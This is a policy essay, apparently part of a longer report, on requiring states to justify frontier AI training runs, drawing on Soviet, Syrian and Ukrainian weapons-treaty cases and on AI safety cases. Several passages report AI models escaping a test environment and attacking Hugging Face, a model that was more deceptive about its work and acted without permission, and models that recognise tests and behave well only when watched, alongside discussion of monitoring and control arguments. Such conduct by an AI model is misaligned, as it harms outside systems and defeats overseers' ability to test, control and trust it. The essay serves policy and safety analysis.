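The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that openly developed vaccines and medicines while secretly developing weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat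 institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can hide a huge programme behind civilian work for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence against a duty to justify, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not exchange declarations until 1987, so before then the Soviet government could break the treaty without filing a false account. When the exchanges began, the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme, and no inspectors had the right to check them.

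The United States also lost little by complying with the treaty. Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his government saw little military use for such weapons when it had nuclear ones. A government that gave up a frontier training run while its rival secretly continued could lose much more.

Syria is a closer case because it had to make a detailed declaration to inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus reportedly killed more than 1,000 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps in its declaration. Mishra (2025), in *UN Hails New Era Of Cooperation Over Syria’s Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, reports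 that Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying them.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to help the inspectors. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* describes three more amendments in June 2026, which would bring the total to 23. They added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

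Inspectors still do not know how much is missing from Syria's declaration. Of the 26 issues they have raised about it since 2014, 19 remain open, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the month to 23 May. Defence24 gave the same count in September. Syria declared 26 locations, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. In May its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In early November they identified equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

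The inspectors had good reason to doubt Assad's declaration from 2014 onwards, so the main failure was in the response. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) notes that no member had received this penalty before. Before the suspension, Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on their opponents. The United States had launched missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks, not to gaps in Syria's declaration.

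Assad's declaration led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, probably more than a ban without declarations would have achieved. Defence24 argues that the declaration also reduced international pressure on Syria while part of the programme stayed hidden. A state that filed a false justification for a training run might benefit in the same way, because other governments would have less reason to keep asking about a run they had already allowed.

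### Hiding behind civilian work

Some technologies make this kind of deception easier than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast its owners can convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and is usually higher when the technology is cheap.

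When military and civilian uses look alike, a state can cheat by passing off military work as civilian. If the technology is also widely used, the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is most severe. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because governments will reject most agreements that could work.

They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and space technology. During those periods, states agreed on limits for only one of the five, in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

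A technology can also become easier or harder to limit by agreement. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Agreement on satellites became harder, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle.

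Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone, with any signs of military use hidden in the code. This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the technologies they tested. It also covers AI in general, while frontier training is much rarer and more expensive, which makes it somewhat like uranium enrichment. Civilian and military enrichment plants also look alike, but they are few and isolated, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states could accept intrusive nuclear inspections. The comparison is weaker for data centres that also serve thousands of ordinary customers, and it does not hold for adapting a finished model, which is cheap and could happen almost anywhere.

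The success with missiles would be hard to repeat with AI training. The Soviet Union had a military reason to put its missiles in silos, which protected them from attack. Disguising them by keeping them at civilian launch sites would have left them exposed. A state that trains a military model in a civilian data centre gives up very little.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could restrict how states use such technologies instead of what they build. In the assistant's case, an agreement would forbid attacks on power grids but would not restrict training. States would then have no reason to lie about a run's purpose, but their rivals could respond only after an attack. That may be tolerable when engineers can repair the damage within days, but not when the harm is irreversible.

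### When lying pays

A simple model shows what would make a state declare honestly. Let G be what a state gains from a secret prohibited run, P the penalty if others catch it, and d the probability that they do. Assume that a state loses the whole gain when it gets caught. Cheating then pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × P,

which is the same as d < G / (G + P).

Suppose a state gains 10 (G) if it cheats undetected and loses 40 (P) if it is caught. It breaks even when its chance of getting caught is 10/50, or 20%. A closed state with a 10% chance of getting caught would cheat, because its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. At a 50% chance, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so a state would not cheat.

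Honesty also has a cost, which the formula leaves out. Let C be what a state loses through delay, disclosure and refusals when it complies, and suppose that a cheat avoids all of it. If C is 5, the honest state ends up with −5 and the closed state with 5. A state will now cheat whenever cheating leaves it better off than −C, so the condition becomes

d < (G + C) / (G + P).

The break-even point rises to 15/50, or 30%. A state with a 25% chance of getting caught would have complied if declaring honestly carried no burden, but now it does better by lying. A demanding duty can therefore lead some states to cheat, as well as put honest states at a disadvantage.

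| Situation | G | P | C | Cheating pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty costs nothing | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| Honesty has a moderate cost | 10 | 40 | 5 | 30% |
| Honesty is expensive | 10 | 40 | 15 | 50% |
| A secret run is worth ten times as much | 100 | 40 | 5 | 75% |
| The penalty is no larger than the cost of honesty | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the last row resembles Syria's situation. Better inspections will not make a government comply if the only penalty is losing its vote and complying means giving up weapons it thinks it needs to survive.

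An AI agreement would need a more serious penalty. The obvious candidate is losing access to advanced chips, but this threat would be weaker against China, the state that worries Washington most, because the United States already denies it the most advanced ones. American negotiators could strengthen the threat by first allowing some sales that they could later stop. Rivals could also respond to a false declaration by resuming their own restricted runs, although punishing the cheat this way would lead to more dangerous training.

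Rivals may also discover the lie too late. Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected, whereas a frontier run takes only months. If rivals discover the lie a year later, the state may already have used the model, and the model may have made the state harder to punish. The state would then keep G after detection, although the formula assumes it would lose it.

Very large penalties also put honest states at risk, because inspectors and intelligence agencies make mistakes. Suppose an honest state has a 5% chance of a wrongful penalty. With P at 40, it would lose 2 on average from wrongful penalties, in addition to the 5 it already loses by being honest. If negotiators raised P to 400, cheating would benefit a state only where d was below about 9%, but the average loss from wrongful penalties would rise to 20, and honest governments might reasonably refuse to join.

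### Making a lie harder to sustain

A detailed declaration raises d because it contains more statements that inspectors can contradict. In November 2018, OPCW inspectors detected a restricted chemical at a Syrian research centre in Barzah. Syria's declaration did not account for the chemical, so the inspectors could ask Syria to explain it. They were still waiting for an answer in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*.

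Suppose the false file on the assistant contains twenty invented details, such as contracts, test results and chip-hours, and inspectors have a 5% chance of exposing each one. If the chances are independent, inspectors have about a 64% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the file contains only the words "a general assistant", inspectors have very little to test.

A state that lies carefully would invent as little as possible. It could train the assistant as declared, serve real customers with it, and lie only about what the intelligence service planned to do next. It could also train the prohibited model on other chips, in which case inspectors would need to account for the country's computing power as well as read the file. Requiring detail therefore works best against states that lie about many things at once or have to keep a story consistent for years.

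An agreement can also make a false declaration itself a breach, just as a notification rule does with an unreported run. A rival could then prove a breach just by showing, for example, that a named hospital never signed the contract in the file. Under a ban without declarations, the same discovery would not prove a breach.

Honest governments also make mistakes in long documents and need a way to correct them. Assad's 20 amendments show how a dishonest government can use the same procedure to admit things only after inspectors have found them. An AI agreement could accept corrections without penalty if a state made them before anyone raised the point, and treat later ones as evidence of concealment. Syria's new government would deserve more patience under any such rule, since it inherited the false declaration. Its foreign minister says Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, according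 to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers give the honest side more chances to catch a lie. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it, intelligence agencies 15% and whistleblowers 10%, the combined chance is about 31%, again assuming independence. This is just above the example's 30% break-even point, so no single source has to be very good. But in a closed state all three could fail for the same reason, such as a security service that watches both the engineers and the inspectors.

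A tip from a spy is also not proof. A government may refuse to show its evidence because that would expose the source, and after the false alarms about Iraq, other governments would have reason to doubt its claim. Secret intelligence may be most useful for deciding which data centre inspectors should visit.

Exchanging files in steps can limit what the honest state loses if all this fails. Both states could exchange files on the same day, starting with older or smaller runs and moving to current ones only after each has checked the other's file. If C is 5 and they divide the process into five equal steps, a state that discovers a lie after the first step has lost only 1. The cheat would also forfeit the benefits of the remaining steps, which adds to P. However, a patient cheat would declare the smaller runs truthfully and lie about the most important one.

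None of these measures requires the two governments to trust each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable safety pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. This answers the first half of Sacks's complaint but not the second, because someone must still be able to tell whether the other side has applied the brakes.

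### Open countries and open models

A country's politics and its companies' AI models often differ in openness, which complicates the objection's usual picture of the United States as the open state and China as the closed one. The Associated Press notes that most American frontier models are closed, with their designs kept secret, while China promotes open models that users elsewhere can adopt cheaply. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them.

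Published weights make some lies riskier. If a Chinese company published a model's weights and declared that the model had no special skill at breaking into networks, foreign researchers could download it and check within days, without asking Beijing for access. They could not do this with an American model whose weights were unpublished.

But the weights do not show who ordered the model, and usually reveal little about its training data. A developer could also publish a harmless version and give a different one to the armed forces. A state that wanted to hide a prohibited model would not publish it, so the openness of other Chinese models would do little to help find it.

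American companies keep more technical secrets, but their employees can talk to journalists, courts can order the release of documents and Congress can question executives. These checks would make it quite dangerous for the American government to file a false declaration about a commercial run. They work less well for classified projects. Journalists exposed the secret American germ plant in 2001, but only after officials had built it.

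The chance of detecting a false declaration therefore depends on the training run as well as the country. Outsiders might learn more about a published Chinese model than about a classified American one, although an unpublished model for the Chinese armed forces would probably be the hardest to check. An agreement could reserve its most intrusive inspections for unpublished models ordered by a ministry, whichever state trained them. The United States would then have to open some of its most secret projects to foreign inspectors, which it might resist as strongly as China would.

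## Can a safety case serve as the justification?

A safety case can provide much of a safety justification, because its author has to show that a system is acceptably safe. It adds little to a purpose justification, since a well-controlled model can still be a weapon. Developers also don't yet know how to write a convincing safety case for the most capable models, especially before training.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

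Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators in sectors such as energy and petrochemicals had mostly given companies design rules. Critics objected that a company could follow the rules without assessing whether its plant was safe. A safety case requires the company itself to argue that its plant is safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the setting in which the case holds, and the objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise, so the format already puts the burden of proof on the developer.

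Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. In their example, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. A developer couldn't show this by testing alone, so the case has to rest mainly on its arguments. After n years of observation without such an event, the developer could be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n, so reaching the threshold would take 30 million years.

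For the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant, a short safety case for the training run alone might look like this:

- **Scope:** The company trains the model in one data centre with no internet connection, and will file a further case before anyone uses the model.
- **Objective:** The run causes no serious harm outside the data centre.
- **First claim:** The model cannot reach outside networks during training.
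  - Evidence: The company's strongest existing models tried to break out of the same environment and failed.
  - Argument: The company will pause the run before the new model becomes much more capable than those models, so it should not get out either.
- **Second claim:** Nobody can steal the half-trained model.
  - Evidence: A hired team tried to steal a dummy file and failed.
  - Argument: The team had at least as much skill, time and inside knowledge as a likely thief.

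Without the first argument, the failed escapes would not be evidence about a stronger model. Developers sometimes leave out this kind of argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI framework for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They come from established safety engineering and law, and their wider criticism is relevant to how a treaty should use safety cases.

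### Four types of argument

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, takes four types of argument from earlier work by Clymer and co-authors. The types differ in how much a developer could show before training.

| Type | What the developer claims | Possible evidence for the assistant | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe | It fails tests of breaking into networks | Only as a forecast |
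| Control | Safeguards would stop the model from causing one | Attempts to defeat the safeguards fail | Partly, by testing the safeguards on older models |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will behave well | Records of its training and behaviour | Hardly at all |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers' assessment, plus a case for trusting them | Only if the developer already has such advisers |

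Inability is the simplest argument, and Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that it could support safety cases for the systems of the time. It is becoming harder to use. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The developer of a still larger model could hardly claim that the model would be bad at attacking networks, and would need a control argument instead.

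One advantage of a control argument is that outsiders can check specific parts of it. OpenAI, for example, aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A model might therefore continue for an hour after the system flags a concern. A reviewer could ask how much damage the model could do in that hour, and an inspector could test whether the alerts arrive on time.

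Trustworthiness is harder to break into checkable parts, but Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, has tried. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
3. They have not tried it during use inside the company.
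4. Observers could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

A state could not support any of the four claims before the assistant's training began, because each requires a model to examine, or at least records of its training.

### How an international agreement could use one

Scher and Thiergart outline how safety cases could work between states. The developer submits a safety case and a plan covering the model's architecture, training data, tests during training, output filters and permitted uses. An international body approves or rejects the case. Verifiers then check that the developer follows the plan and that nobody does frontier training outside an approved plan. This is the rule of prior approval, with a safety case as the required filing.

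A developer might depart from its plan even if it meant to follow it. Scher and Thiergart point out that the plan may prove technically difficult, and that the experiments and monitoring cost money. The safety case also limits what the developer may do with the model. If it covers only internal AI research, the developer can't use the model to run a pharmaceutical business, however profitable that would be.

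Verifiers would confidentially re-run parts of the training. They would also need to know that the experiments cited in the safety case happened and gave the reported results, so Scher and Thiergart suggest recording experiments in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. If the case relies on control, the developer would keep the model's weights in a few secure places, where verifiers could see that the safeguards apply to every copy.

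Compute accounting could help rule out training outside the plan, as long as frontier models still need very large runs. If they don't, verifiers would have to rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart also consider tracking the people who know how to build such models, which they think is promising but bad for privacy and sovereignty. Governments would probably resist letting a rival track their best engineers.

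Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that even perfect checks would show only that a developer had followed its safety case, not that the safety case was adequate. They think an ideal agreement might rest on approved safety cases, but in November 2024 they considered AI safety too poorly understood for that, so they built their main example around a compute limit instead. Since then, OpenAI has begun to work out what a safety case for training should contain.

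### What OpenAI asks of itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tightened security and gathered evidence from smaller runs.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results, usually after the model has learned to predict text. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this "an aspirational north star". It conceded that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because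 each new level of capability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's guidelines. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The team responsible for the training has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

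Auditors should have enough access to check whether the safety case is valid, and the company's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read it. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if, for example, a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

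An international agreement could borrow most of this procedure. The dissent would be especially useful to foreign reviewers, who would otherwise have to find the weak points in a long technical document themselves. They would also see the developer's response. But a company that expected a rival government to read the dissent might choose a lenient critic to write it.

The guidelines also leave gaps that a treaty would have to fill. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. They also don't cover the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text, so the developer could complete that stage before the guidelines required any documentation.

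By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model's behaviour is aligned, meaning that it matches what people want. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI said these requirements slow its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

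This suggests that the reviews have some force. It is weaker evidence that the safety cases are good, because OpenAI had described proper ones as an aspiration only seven weeks earlier. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises the September list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, since a developer can address every listed risk and still miss one that nobody thought of.

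### Safe weapons and unsafe assistants

Safety cases are common for weapons. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one widely used notation. A safety case can support the claim that an aircraft is unlikely to crash or release a bomb by accident, but it does not have to cover whom the air force intends to bomb.

An intelligence service could write a similar safety case for a model that breaks into power grids. It could train the model in an isolated building, vet everyone who works there and monitor every copy. Its control argument might be stronger than a commercial developer's, because a few dozen trained operators are easier to supervise than millions of customers. A rival that read the case would have good reason to think that the weapon would not cause harm by accident, but it would still not feel safe.

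A run with a harmless purpose can also be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident arose during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Regulators want developers to find out what their models can do, so a justification based on the test's purpose would probably have satisfied everyone. Even a safety case could have missed the danger if it had covered only training. A safety case would therefore have to cover every time anyone runs the model, including unfinished versions of it.

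A drafter can use the scope of a safety case to bring purpose into it. If the assistant's safety case covers only hospitals and offices, a sale to a military cyber unit would fall outside it. An agreement could treat that sale as a breach, whatever anyone had intended during training.

But developers would prefer a broad scope. Buhl and colleagues expect the setting to often be widespread use by many people for open-ended tasks, which is little more specific than "a general assistant". Their sketch would also let a developer use roughly 10% of the original compute for further training before needing a new case. For the assistant, this would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably far more than an intelligence service would need to adapt it for attacks. An agreement would therefore still need a continuing duty to report further training and new military customers.

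A state would thus have to file a purpose justification alongside the safety case.

### Forecasting the model

Much of a safety case filed before training would have to be forecasts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that a company could report in advance on matters including the dates, the compute, the training data, and the model's capabilities and risks. The company largely controls the dates, compute and data, but it would have to predict the capabilities and risks.

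Experience with a very similar model may not be enough to forecast how a new one will behave. According to thezvi, who quotes the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety case based on the assumption that the new model would behave at least as well as the old one would have been wrong.

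Smaller runs give better evidence than a forecast alone, and OpenAI used them in August before deciding on its largest run. But this evidence is inconclusive if some abilities or behaviors appear only at full scale.

An approving body could instead approve training in stages. It might let the assistant's developer use the first 10²⁶ FLOP based on a control argument, since the developer can test its data centre's defences in advance. The body's experts would then test the half-trained model before allowing the next stage. If they paused the run three times for three days each, the idle chips would cost about $43 million at the earlier price of $4.8 million a day. That is roughly 9% of what the Grok 4 run cost, and it would be less if the developer could use the chips for something else.

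Staged permission also makes the burden of proof fairer, because a developer would have to supply evidence only once training had progressed far enough to produce it. But a company that has already spent $300 million on a run will press hard for permission to finish it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress.

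Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A test catches 90% of such models and never fails a good one. If p is the reviewer's starting estimate and m is the chance that a bad model passes, then after a pass the chance that the model is bad is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

With p and m both at 10%, this comes to about 1.1%, so the test is very informative. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a bad model can recognise the test and behave well throughout. The test then catches only 45% of bad models, m rises to 55%, and a pass leaves the risk at about 5.8%. Even unlimited repeats would only lower the risk to 5.3%, because they would never catch the models that recognise the test.

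This weakens trustworthiness arguments most, but it can also weaken inability arguments, because a model might hide a skill. Control arguments are less affected, because a reviewer can assume that the model will try to misbehave and ask only whether the safeguards would stop it.

But many of those safeguards depend on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If the grader in reinforcement learning could see this reasoning and punished bad intentions, the model might learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide the reasoning from automated graders. Even so, its models' reasoning has become harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that one of them investigated why this happened in Astra-class models. So a control argument that was sound for one model may not be sound for the next.

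### Authors with an interest in the answer

The people who write a safety case usually want to train the model. They choose which tests to run and which results to emphasise, and they may believe their own argument too easily. Buhl and colleagues note a long-standing criticism that safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are very difficult to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

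Commercial pressure makes this worse. Months before OpenAI's models escaped, two employees warned top executives about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. A government that feared falling behind a rival could put the same pressure on the officials checking the file.

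OpenAI's written dissents and vetoes would make such warnings harder to ignore, but the critic and the senior reviewers all work for the company. Around the time it published the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

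Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. For a safety case, it matters what the remaining employees believe, since someone who fears for their job will write a milder dissent even if the fear is mistaken. An agreement would need at least one reviewer whose career does not depend on the developer or its government. (Finding such a reviewer is a problem of its own.)

### What safety engineers would change

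Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In their view, published AI examples mostly argue that a model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers also test aircraft, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. A safety case should record such decisions from the start of development until the system is retired.

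This criticism supports asking for a justification before training, when a developer can still change the data or the design. But Feakins and colleagues object to a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A treaty that required a safety case only before training would be open to the same objection. The developer should have to keep the same case up to date through testing, release and later changes.

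They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone has already decided. One remedy is a hazard log, which lists everything that could cause harm and can link each entry to the action needed to reduce the risk. Inspectors could compare successive versions of the log. If the assistant's developer listed theft of the weights in March but not in June, the inspectors could ask what had changed.

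One example safety case starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe, and covers two ways it might. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could pretend to share its developers' aims. For each danger, it sets out measures during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each measure.

For weapons, the argument is that a developer can't remove all the dangerous information from so much training text. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training is imperfect, so further safeguards are needed, and some risk will remain. A named risk owner must then decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. In a treaty, naming this person would prevent a company and its government from each claiming that the other had made the decision.

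British safety regulation requires the owner to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth. Feakins and colleagues think this rule also eases the problem that a severe enough harm would rule out any system, however unlikely the harm.

The rule is harder to apply between states. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to decide together how much risk to tolerate, but a catastrophe could also harm people in countries that had no part in the decision. Governments would also judge their own training runs more leniently than a rival's. Unless the agreement set a tolerable level of risk, each state could judge its own runs compliant and reject its rivals' safety cases.

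## Who would judge a justification?

If a rival objects to a government's justification for training the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP assistant, someone has to decide whether it meets the standard of proof. The burden of proof determines which government loses if the evidence is insufficient, but not who judges the evidence, and both governments have an interest in the ruling.

The agreement's drafters could let a justification be judged by the declaring state itself, the other parties to the agreement, a technical secretariat that works for all of them, a panel of independent experts, or a political body such as the UN Security Council.

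### Five possible judges

| Judge | Competence | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Ability to reach a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring state | High, if its regulator can hire specialists | None from the state | Full | Days or weeks | Always decides, usually in its own favour |
| Other parties | Very uneven | Each has its own interests | Little, because the rival is one of them | Months | Poor if they need consensus |
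| Technical secretariat | Good, if well staffed | Depends on who appoints its head | Good, on site and under strict rules | Weeks | Good on facts, weaker on purpose |
| Panel of experts | Potentially the highest | Depends on their past and future employers | Good, if both sides accept the members | Weeks, once somebody has chosen the members | Good if it can vote |
| Security Council | Low | Low | Little | Days if the major powers agree | None if a permanent member objects |

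Letting the declaring state judge its own justification has two advantages. Its regulator can demand any document from the company, and no secrets have to leave the country. Most existing proposals for approving training would in effect leave the decision to that state. But its approval will not reassure a rival that suspects its government of wanting a weapon.

A secretariat and a panel would recruit similar people. A secretariat is permanent, so its staff can build up experience across files and work in secure offices. A panel can bring in a specialist who would never take a permanent job, but the two sides may spend weeks rejecting each other's candidates.

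The Security Council is the only one of the five that can impose sanctions binding on every country. It is also the least suitable judge of the leading AI states, because the United States and China can each veto a decision against themselves.

### Russia's questions about Ukrainian laboratories

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have twice met formally to consider a complaint, and failed both times to agree on a finding. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes both cases. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft. Twelve other states sent comments, and after five and a half months the British chairman reported that he could not reach a definitive conclusion. Zanders, who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, doubts that more expertise would have helped,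 because Cuba and the United States both had to agree to any finding.

Russia used the same procedure in 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological research. The laboratories did receive American money, under a 2005 agreement to keep pathogens and expertise from spreading to people who might use them to make weapons.

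On 13 June Russia sent the United States its questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States answered that the attached documents were unreadable or almost unreadable, and promised a response within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting. It had already taken its allegations to the Security Council three times. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a brief on the dispute, notes that states usually see consultation as the step before the Council.

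Delegates from 89 member states heard the arguments in private in Geneva that September. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) describes some of them. Russia asked whether three American patents on technology for weaponising toxins broke the treaty. The United States replied that a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not authorise anyone to produce it. Russia also claimed that two American-funded projects aimed to turn migratory birds into weapons. The United States said the projects collected data on bird diseases to help track avian influenza.

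Zanders reports that the Russian delegation kept raising new issues while the Americans and Ukrainians answered the ones they knew about. On the first day of the September session, other delegates found that the Russians were already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome.

Seven other states joined that statement. *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that more than five times as many countries backed the United States and Ukraine as backed Russia. But the *Final report* (2022) of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting records only that states reached no consensus on the outcome.

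In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI of the convention. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. Some members wanted the text to define the commission's mandate and methods. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia put its first draft to the vote unchanged.

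The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft; the United States, Britain and France opposed it; and the other ten members abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*, 2022). A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even without the three votes against, and they did not count as vetoes.

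### Demands made in bad faith

Russia prepared a statement deploring the outcome before the discussion had finished, which is fairly strong evidence that no answer would have satisfied it. Its objections did not stop the laboratories' work, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows an accused state to continue its activities when the members cannot agree.

A duty to justify could have reversed that result. If Ukraine had needed the meeting's approval to run its laboratories, and the meeting had still decided by consensus, Russia could have made the laboratories unlawful just by repeating that it was not satisfied. The same rule would let a rival stop the assistant without finding anything wrong with the file.

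An agreement that shifts the burden of proof therefore has to let someone other than the objector decide when a question has been answered. Excluding the two sides from the vote would help only if the other states did not all have to agree, because Russia had allies among them. Requiring a majority of the 89 states present might not have settled the matter either, since by the Bulletin's count somewhat more than 40 backed the United States and Ukraine. A majority of the states that took a side would have settled it easily.

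Several Security Council members also applied tests that the convention does not specify. Ghana wanted a compelling prima facie case before any investigation. Norway found that Russia's documents consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions, and objected to letting the complaining state draft the resolution on its own complaint. Zanders concludes that a state that fails to persuade one body should bring substantial new evidence to the next.

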